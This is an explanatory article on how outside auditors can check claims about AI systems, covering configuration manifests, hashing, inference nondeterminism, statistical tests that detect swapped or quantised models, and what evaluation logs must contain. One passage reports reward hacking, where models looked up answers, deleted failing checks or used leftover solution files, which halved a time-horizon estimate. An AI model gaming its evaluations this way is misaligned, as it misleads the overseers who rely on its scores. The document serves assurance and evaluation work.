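# Evidence-Based and Confidence-Based Assurance of AI Systems: What a Third Party Must Be Able to Inspect

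## What it means for assurance to rest on evidence

Assurance of an AI system means giving people outside the team that built it good grounds to believe a claim about it. Customers want such grounds before they buy, and so do insurers, investors and regulators, since few of them can see how the system works. These grounds can be of very different kinds.

Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant to online shops and tells them it does not leak customer data. One shop asks why it should believe this. The company could send its data-protection policy, which requires staff to test every release for leaks, and a score showing that the assistant passed 99.7% of the company's privacy tests. Or it could send the same score with the exact version of the assistant, the 2,000 test conversations, the assistant's full replies, the instructions for judging them, and the six conversations that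 failed.

A stranger given the second package can read the six failures and see that the assistant gave an order history to someone who knew only the customer's name. She may decide that six leaks in 2,000 conversations are tolerable, but "does not leak" would still be the wrong wording. She may also discover that 1,500 of the conversations ran against an empty customer database, so the assistant had nothing to leak and those passes mean nothing. She could not have learned any of this from the first package, although both contain the same 99.7% figure.

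The company in this example is the builder: the organisation that develops or deploys an AI system and makes the claim about it. An auditor is an independent third party that checks the builder's claim and states its own conclusion. What the auditor works from is the technical record, meaning the stored versions, test runs, attacks, traces and decisions on which the claim rests. (A trace is a step-by-step log of what the system received, produced and did.)

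A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the model together with its prompts, tools, data sources, settings and safeguards. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes problems in assurance. For example, whether a shop's AI assistant leaks customer orders depends on what the builder connected the model to and which filters are in between. If the model has no connection to the order database, it cannot leak the orders in it. A privacy score for the model alone is therefore poor evidence about the assistant.

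The word "claim" has a stricter meaning here than in conversation. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with a limit on the uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "Our assistant does not leak customer data" does not meet this definition. A statement that does might read, "Over the next three months, with these tools connected, this version of the assistant will disclose another customer's details in fewer than one conversation in a thousand." A second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), replaced the first and keeps claims, argument and evidence as its essential concepts. Training slides from the security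 firm NCC Group (2026) define assurance in the same words as the 2019 edition and note that assurance is by definition about a claim.

Builders also make representations, which are formal statements that the auditor accepts without checking. An example is a signed letter saying that the company has disclosed every privacy incident it knows of. Auditors can legitimately use these statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists signed management statements among the ordinary sources an auditor may draw on, along with system logs and staff interviews.

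### Evidence and confidence

Evidence-based and confidence-based assurance both aim to provide confidence. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes assurance in general as providing confidence that a system will work as required and do no harm, and the shop that reads the policy document wants that confidence. The two kinds differ in what the confidence rests on and in whether an outsider could discover that it is misplaced.

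Confidence-based assurance rests on the builder's word, reputation and summary scores. An outsider who doubts it can ask for more reassurance but has nothing to examine. Evidence-based assurance rests on a technical record that an outsider can use to reach the builder's conclusion or reject it. Being able to reject it matters more. If the builder includes only the conversations that went well, the record can never count against the claim and is only promotional material.

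No standard defines the contrasting labels "evidence-based" and "confidence-based." The second is slightly awkward because the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition makes justified confidence the goal of all assurance. Most real assurance mixes the two approaches. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype process, run by an outsider to avoid conflicts of interest. The process includes an interview protocol for each person with a stake in the system and a matrix for scoring the system against best practice. What an engineer says in an interview is still testimony, but it starts to become evidence when the assessor asks for and reads the test logs the engineer mentioned.

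Even the stranger with the second package has to trust that the company sent her all the conversations it ran and not the best 2,000 out of 5,000. On Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels, the auditor relies more on the company's statements at the lower levels. It therefore helps to ask which parts of an audit's conclusion rest on the record and which rest on the company's statements.

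A good record of tests does not settle every claim either. If the assistant had leaked in none of the 2,000 conversations, the true rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence, be as high as about one leak in 670, or about 150 leaks a day at 100,000 conversations a day. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that where people need very high confidence, testing is not enough and engineers must also thoroughly understand the system's internal design and operation. Nobody fully understands a large language model in this way, so some claims have to be weakened to match the evidence.

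### Documentation, transparency and logs

A builder can write extensive documentation about a system and still produce very little evidence. The data-protection policy in the example documents what the company intended. Even if that intention was sincere and the policy is well written, nobody can learn from it whether an engineer ran the leak tests before last Tuesday's release.

Transparency depends on who can see the information. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for information that a company discloses fully to the public, though they note that others also use it for private disclosure to a regulator. By their definition, a published score is transparent even if nobody can check it. A complete test record that only two auditors can read may be excellent evidence, but it is not transparent.

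Logs come closest to evidence because a machine writes them as events happen. But a builder who alone controls a log decides how long to keep it and which parts others see, and could drop or alter entries without an outsider noticing. A log can support a claim to a sceptic only if the sceptic can connect its entries to the claim and has some reason to think the log is complete and unaltered.

### The claims that are hardest to check

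The gap between claim and evidence may be widest where most depends on the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, about published claims that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, for example to release. They say that in most of machine learning, the more consequential a result is, the more strongly other people expect to be able to rerun it. Researchers who report a result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, supply code, model weights and a fixed set of test images. A company that reports a safety evaluation usually supplies only a summary number. It supplies a passage of prose for red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and almost no method that an outsider could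 trace for the overall conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this pattern the "evidential inversion".

They divide the claims into five types.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What builders typically withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a safety test | The prompts, the model version, the scoring rubric and the procedure for judging replies | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
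| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the base model, the evaluation software and the reward model, which scores replies during training | The reward model and the evaluation software, almost always |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found that the model gives no help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | The test protocol, the scope of the tests, the threshold and the reasons for it | The protocol and the reasons for the threshold, almost always |
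| Controllability | A model trained on a written set of principles refuses 99% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safeguards | The jailbreak prompts, the principles, the rubric and the model version | The prompts and the rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access, since only insiders did the testing |

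The red-team summary is probably the weakest example. A reader who does not know the threshold in "no uplift above threshold" cannot tell what finding would have contradicted it, and by the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition the statement is not yet a claim. The harmlessness example has a milder problem. HarmBench is a public test, so anyone can obtain its prompts, but the reader does not know how the company judged the replies. A judge who counts a polite half-answer as a refusal will get a higher score from the same outputs.

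Fairly generous disclosure does not by itself give a third party enough evidence to check safety claims. In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute each published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently observable, but they found that key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and that a third party could not reproduce the safety claims.

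Their ranking of claims from "high" reproducibility down to "near zero" is partly a matter of judgement. For figures they rely on Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, who scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its main model. The average was 40.69, against 58 in 2024. The fall is not like for like: only nine indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were entirely new, and seven companies submitted reports of their own where 14 had done so the year before. Some of it is real all the same. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and did not in 2025. (Vishwarupe and colleagues give a fall of nine points, for a weighted average of flagship developers, which is a different measure from the Index's headline one.)

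Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on the Index's indicators for model information, which cover details such as the model's size and architecture. An auditor could check a claim about leaks without knowing either. The indicators on evaluations are more relevant to assurance. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only those from AI21 Labs and IBM were reproducible. Four published evaluations of risk at release, and only IBM's was reproducible. Three published tests of how well their mitigations work, and none of these were reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from ability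 and how much from memorization.

Whether these counts show an inversion depends on which companies are included. Out of all 13 companies, two had reproducible results for capabilities, one for risks and none for mitigations, which fits the argument. But of the four companies that published risk evaluations, one had reproducible results, compared with only two of the twelve that published capability evaluations. These numbers are too small for either ordering to be strong evidence. The steeper drop is in publication, from twelve companies for capabilities to four for risks and three for mitigations.

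The Index also covers only models that were current in May 2025, and it measures public disclosure. A builder with a low score may hold a complete record and show it to auditors in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for confidential expert review where publication would be unsafe, and for a narrower claim where even confidential review is impossible. Rerunning a test has limits too, since a test that anyone can repeat may still measure the wrong thing. Anyone could rerun the leak test against the empty database and get the same worthless passes, but the record lets someone discover that the database is empty.

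### Whether the builder's word is enough

There are good reasons to rely on the builder, which knows the system better than anyone else and can test it without negotiating for access. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged that internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones. Internal evaluations are also quicker. Audits cost money, deeper ones cost more, and Brundage and colleagues concede that a change to the system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For a tool that suggests recipe titles, the builder's word is probably good enough.

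Some details also have to stay secret. A prompt that reliably gets weapons advice from a model is dangerous, and a precise description of a safeguard helps people who want to break it. And secrecy can make companies more honest with themselves. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, those assessments would be less thorough and reveal fewer problems.

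Most of these points support letting the builder do the testing, but they do not justify withholding the results from everyone else. The builder's expertise makes it the right party to produce the record. The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish that record, but the builder could still show it to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Companies already open sensitive files to financial auditors and penetration testers. The point about candour is harder to answer. Staff who expect an outsider to read the file may write less in it, and a promise of confidentiality presumably reduces that effect without removing it.

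Other industries have tried relying on the builder. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration delegated more and more certification work to aircraft manufacturers, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues, who take these figures from a 2020 US House committee report, add that in internal surveys 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The surveys do not prove that self-certification caused the crashes, but they weaken the argument from expertise, because Boeing's technical experts did raise concerns and were often overruled by managers trying to meet a schedule.

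Self-declaration can also work reasonably well. For many products in the European Union, the manufacturer declares that the product meets safety rules and attaches the CE mark. It must base that declaration on tests against agreed standards, keep detailed technical documentation that someone else may inspect, and accept legal responsibility if the product later proves unsafe. Authorities spot-check products and can order recalls, and high-risk products need review by an accredited outside body.

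The CE mark also shows that legal liability depends on claims that can be checked. A court or regulator can hold a manufacturer to its declaration because it can compare the declaration with a standard and a test file. If an AI company says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which Brundage and colleagues give as an example of a trivial claim, a court or regulator could hardly prove the statement false. Liability may even reduce what companies report. Wan and colleagues suggest that firms disclose less about risks than about capabilities because good capability scores help sales, while a reported risk could bring lawsuits.

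Outside checks have already proved useful in AI. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and that developers then fixed them. But bringing in a third party is not enough by itself. Arthur Andersen was an outside auditor with access to the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so Andersen had a strong financial reason to keep its client satisfied and was partly checking work it had helped to design. A technical record also gives some protection against these conflicts of interest, because a second auditor can examine the same files and dispute the first auditor's conclusions.

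## Recording exactly which system was tested

A second auditor can dispute the first one's conclusion only if both know which system the files describe, and a model's name is not enough to identify it. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Someone who tested it that month and recorded only its name cannot now tell which version they tested.

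Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this case to show how hosted AI differs from ordinary software. A public notice of a software flaw lists the affected versions, and because a published version does not change, anyone can check whether they have one. But a request to a hosted model reaches whatever combination of weights, system prompts, retrieval tools, filters, settings, hardware and serving software the provider is running at that moment, and the provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

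"We tested GPT-4o" also leaves out everything that the shop assistant's builder added to the model.

### The configuration manifest

A configuration manifest lists every component and setting in use when a system produced a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a configuration as the "exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to record the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings alongside the full logs. Without these details, it may be impossible to interpret the logs later.

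A short manifest for the shop assistant's leak test could look like the first two columns below. Each hash, shortened here, is a code computed from a file's contents.

| Field | Sample entry | How a change could alter the leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot and provider | example-model-2026-09-14, from the developer's own service; weight hash unknown | Another snapshot may be more or less willing to give out order details |
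| System prompt | prompt_v31.txt, SHA-256 9c1e…07ab | Without the line "check the customer's email address first", leaks could become common |
| Tools and permissions | order_lookup: read only, needs an order number; refunds: off | If the tool also accepts a name, the assistant can reach strangers' orders |
| Retrieval data | test_orders.db, 40,000 invented customers, SHA-256 51d0…e2f4 | With an empty database, every conversation passes |
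| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, at most 800 tokens (words or parts of words) | A higher temperature makes unlikely replies more frequent; a lower limit may cut a reply off before the leak |
| Reasoning budget | medium | With more working-out before each reply, the model may notice that a customer's story does not fit |
| Input and output filters | privacy-filter 2.3, on | With the filter off, leaks that it would have blocked count as failures |
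| Harness commit | 4be71d9 | A harness that ends each conversation after one question misses leaks that need persistence |
| Grader version | instructions v7, judge-model-2026-08-02 | A grader that overlooks partial addresses turns failures into passes |
| Date and time | 3 October 2026, 09:10–11:45 UTC | The provider may have had a fault or released an update that day |

The harness and the grader are not parts of the assistant, but changing either can change its score. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness condensed the earlier steps of a long task so that the model kept the relevant details. A low score from a simpler harness would have been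 weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

The record should name the provider as well as the model snapshot, because several companies may serve the same model. Some quantise it, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities across providers. It also wants evaluators to note whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

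A builder that rents a model cannot fill in every field, because it never sees the weight files and may know nothing about the serving software. It should write "unknown" in those fields, as in the sample, because an empty field could also mean that somebody forgot. The manifest is evidence if the harness writes each entry as the test starts, though the auditor still needs a reason to think that nobody edited it afterwards. A manifest that an engineer fills in from memory a week later is only a representation.

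### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same code.

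If the auditor hashes the prompt file the company sent her and gets the code in the manifest, she can be confident that her file is identical to the one hashed for the manifest. She cannot conclude that the assistant used that file during the test, since the company could have hashed one prompt and loaded another. To know which prompt was tested, she needs a hash from the software that loads it, or she needs to load the prompt and run the test herself. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but the difference could be one stray space.

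Git, the system most programmers use to store their code, names each saved version, called a commit, with a hash of its contents. The harness commit in the manifest can therefore refer to only one version of the code. A branch name such as "main" moves to the newest commit each time someone saves work to that branch. A tag such as "release-2" normally stays on one commit, but people can move or delete it.

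A hash of a prompt template can miss changes in the prompt that the model receives. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of language models on different processors. The template for one model, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt from earlier tests. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different processors when none would have otherwise, which looked just like a hardware effect. The template's hash would have been the same on both days, but a hash of the full text that the model received would have exposed the problem immediately.

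### Moving names and silent changes

Many model names are aliases that the provider points at successive snapshots, so customers can get improvements without changing their code. Like a Git branch, an alias can later refer to a different version, so it isn't enough to identify which one was tested. The usual remedy is to request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the provider promises not to change.

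OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each reply, the "system fingerprint", that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. None of the names had a stable fingerprint. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 came closest, with 37 different fingerprints, while the alias gpt-4.1 had 223. Each name's most frequent fingerprint appeared in under 19% of its replies. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot.

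These numbers do not show that OpenAI altered the weights of its dated snapshots. A fingerprint may change because a request reached a different group of servers or a newer version of the serving software, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint means. But a fingerprint that changes this often is no use to an auditor who wants to know whether anything important has changed. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

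Changes in serving software can alter a model's output even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. Starting on August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. This bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

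Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. An outside auditor could easily have missed it too, since at a rate of 0.8%, a test of 250 requests would include about two misrouted ones. The faulty routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server tended to return to it while others saw nothing unusual. On Amazon's cloud service the misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An auditor who had tested "Claude Sonnet 4" through Google that month would have learned very little about what Anthropic's direct customers were getting. If the manifest records the provider and the date, a reader of the postmortem can at least tell which old results to doubt.

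### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even with a complete manifest and no bugs, an auditor who repeats a test will often get different replies. Much of this variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory removes the randomness.

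The same AI model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 0.1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the varying order mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

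The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning.

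That method works on only one type of chip. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the batch size and the number and type of processors, and found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test changed by up to 9% at temperature zero. They reduced the problem by calculating with more digits. Cooper and colleagues have since fixed the order of additions for the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, and got results identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia chips. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method. Results from other parts of the model could in principle still differ between chips.

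An auditor who has the weights and controls the machine can therefore reasonably ask for identical outputs, although the system will run more slowly. Identical outputs are useful when a dispute is about one particular reply. An auditor who queries a busy commercial service usually cannot expect them, and should aim for the same distribution of outputs, meaning the same kinds of reply with the same frequencies. For many claims, the distribution is what matters anyway. If the shop assistant leaked in six of 2,000 conversations, it might leak in three or ten the next time even if nothing had changed, and a claim about its leak rate already allows for that variation.

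### Testing identity by asking questions

Suppose the auditor examined the assistant in March and wants to know in June whether customers are getting the same one, but she can only send it questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the service she doubts. The reference can be a copy of the model she runs herself, or the same service at an earlier date. She then calculates the p-value, which is how often a difference at least as large as the one she sees would arise by chance if both sets of replies came from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a level she chose beforehand, often 5%, she concludes that the two differ.

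The test can raise a false alarm about an unchanged service or miss a real change. At the 5% level, one in 20 tests of an unchanged service should raise a false alarm, or two to three a year for an auditor who tests every week. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that did not match the weights Meta had published.

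*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that uses few enough resources to run routinely. It is designed for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Some relays seem to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price while its replies matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

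The test works because language models asked for a random number don't choose evenly, and each has its own set of numbers that it gives most often. Suppose the assistant answered "seven" in 700 of 1,000 replies in March but in only 20 of 50 in June. Based on both samples together, the auditor would expect about 34 sevens among the 50 June replies. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected for each answer in each sample. Here it is about 19.9, and a gap that large would arise by chance about eight times in a million.

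Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each and get a p-value for each question. A changed model may differ on only one of the five, so they combine the p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. They take the average, T, of tan(π(½ − p)) over the questions, and the combined p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. Four uninformative p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 combine to 0.005, which is still clear evidence of a difference.

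They tried this on 16 models, each posing as every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. That accuracy is averaged over 15 impostors for every honest case, so it mostly reflects how often the test catches impostors. A false-alarm rate of 5% would lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points.

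The test detects a difference in behaviour, which can have causes other than a swapped model. Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings. With a minor change, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed once the system prompt included instructions such as answering in lowercase or using a particular format. Such a failure is a false alarm if the builder claims only to use the same model, but if the claim covers the whole assistant, a new system prompt is a change the auditor wants to find.

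A test can allow for such differences, but then it may miss more. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for catching providers that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, which she uses to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. She then adjusts for the overall temperature and counts the replies that remain very surprising. She raises an alarm only if the count is higher than she would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

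The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', had no power once the company had adjusted them to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings. However, the new test's power never rose above 7% when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform and giving long answers. The auditor also has to decide what counts as legitimate. Mei and colleagues included quantised weights, and services that ran a heavily quantised version of one of the two models almost always passed.

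Quantisation is hard to detect, even with a test designed to detect it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that for a smaller model, Gao and colleagues' test usually had a power close to 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The gap between this and the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported suggests that a test's power depends heavily on the model, the prompts and the kind of change. An auditor who reports that the assistant "passed an identity test" should therefore also report which changes the test could have detected, and how often.

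Repeated checks for changes to a model are getting cheaper. Some services return token probabilities along with the text, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these to detect a single step of extra training. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, so that a tiny change in the model visibly shifts its answers. This method was nearly as accurate as methods that use token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

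A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can defeat any of these tests. Five requests for a random choice, each repeated 50 times, are easy to spot, and the provider could send just those to the audited model. Ordinary questions, like those in Mei and colleagues' test, are harder to pick out, but Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of questions works against a provider that has tuned its system to them.

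Stronger proof requires the provider's help. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the provider share the seed, the number that determines the random draws. A checker with the same model can then predict the reply almost exactly, without comparing frequencies. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe secure hardware that signs each reply and ties it to the weights and settings in use, so any change in them is visible. They say the key management this would require at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI systems.

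## What the record of an evaluation run must contain

Once the auditor knows which assistant the company tested, she can ask how the company arrived at 99.7%. An evaluation run is one execution of a defined test on one identified system. In the shop example, a harness (software that gives a system its test tasks and collects the answers) played the customer in 2,000 conversations. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decided whether each conversation contained a leak, and the harness turned the 2,000 verdicts into a percentage. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, and nobody could spot them from the percentage alone.

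### From test question to published score

Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, writes one log file per run. The file starts with the run's status, such as "success", "cancelled" or "error", along with the test, the model, the settings, the commit of the test code and the overall results. It then has an entry for each test item, called a sample in Inspect. Each entry contains the input, target, messages, model output, scores and a timed list of events, including every call to the model and its tools.

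In conversation 1,204 of the leak test, the test item is a message from an invented customer who gives her name, says she has lost her order number and asks what she bought last month. The target is that the assistant reveals nothing until she confirms her email address. Without a record of the target, the auditor could not tell what the company counted as a leak.

She also needs the exact form of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on its o3 model. OpenAI asked o3 to solve laboratory problems in virology by picking the one correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran a slightly different set of questions and asked both models to pick every correct option. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored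 35%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

The record should include the rendered prompt, which is the full text the model receives after the harness adds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any earlier messages to the customer's message. Errors in this step can go unnoticed. For instance, a harness that shortens long conversations to fit a limit may cut out the request for order details, and an assistant that never received the request will probably pass.

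The record should also contain the model's full reply, even if the harness scores only part of it. A harness that searches for "ANSWER: B" will mark "The answer is (B)" as wrong, and an outsider needs the full text to correct the error. Some providers withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, so a customer's log cannot include it. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given this reasoning to METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models, for their evaluations.

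The log of conversation 1,204 shows that the assistant called its order_lookup tool with only a name and got back five orders, although the manifest lists an order number as required. Either the manifest is wrong or the tool has a bug, and the auditor would not have known to look for either problem from the assistant's reply alone. The auditor can also tell from the logged tool calls that the database was empty in 1,500 of the other conversations, because order_lookup returned "no such customer" for every name.

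The auditor also needs the grader's verdict on each conversation, the reason for it and, if the grader is a model, the full prompt it received and its full reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep "judge logs" of the grader's work as well as "task logs" of the tested model's work.

The auditor can now recalculate the score from the stored grades. She leaves out the 1,500 conversations with the empty database, because the assistant had nothing to leak in them. All six leaks came from the other 500, so the leak rate is 1.2% instead of 0.3%. She can also regrade the stored replies under a stricter definition of a leak, and Inspect has a command that does this without running the model again. If the company had kept only the 99.7% score, she could do neither. She would have to run a new test, which would be impossible if that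 version of the assistant no longer existed.

The score also depends on the rule for combining grades. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any question in a test and gets five attempts at each. Its average score is 20%. Its score is 67% if one success in five counts as solving the question, and 6% if three are required. All three figures are correct, and someone who has the individual grades can work out any of them.

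### Checking the grader

Reading 2,000 conversations takes people a long time, so the grader is often a second language model. Suppose the grader catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If six of the 2,000 conversations contain leaks, it will flag about 25 on average, and about 20 of those will be false alarms. The company would report a leak rate of about 1.3% when the true rate is 0.3%. The rarer the failure, the more a small rate of false alarms distorts the score.

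A grader that never flags anything would agree with a human expert on 99.7% of these conversations, yet it would catch no leaks. The auditor therefore needs to know both the share of real leaks that the grader catches and the share of harmless conversations that it flags.

The network wants evaluators to check model graders against human judgement on a representative sample. That may not be enough for rare failures. A random sample of 200 of these conversations would contain none of the six leaks more than half the time, and could not then be used to estimate how many leaks the grader misses. The company could add conversations with planted leaks and record which ones they are.

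Human grades can also correct the score, through a technique the network mentions called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, a model grader passes, say, 80% of 500 answers. Experts then grade a random 100 of them and pass 74, where the grader passed 81. The grader's pass rate was seven points too high on this sample, so the estimate for the whole test drops to 73%. The correction has its own margin of error because it comes from only 100 answers.

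Sometimes a grader applies its rules correctly but the result is still wrong because the model cheated. Models have looked up answers online, deleted checks that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI describes how it affected METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. People then read the transcripts and found that some successes came from reward hacking. When METR disallowed those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

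OpenAI says that evaluators should report which successes they disqualified and why. This is good advice because people can disagree about whether a shortcut is cheating, and here that decision halved the result. An outsider who has the transcripts can decide for herself. Faulty questions, such as those with a missing file or an incorrect answer key, can also lower a score, and a reader can find them in the transcripts of failed attempts.

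### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. They may rewrite the prompt, give the model better tools, allow it more attempts or find ways around its refusals. A model that passes a test of dangerous skills without cheating has those skills, however little effort the testers made, but a model that fails may lack them or may not have been tested hard enough. A developer who wants to release the model has a reason to stop trying early.

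A low danger score therefore means little without a record of the elicitation. In the hacking test described earlier, the model was still improving at the largest budget, and OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound in such cases. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. Even at a 2% success rate, an attacker who pays $5 per attempt and can tell when one has worked would spend about $250 per success on average.

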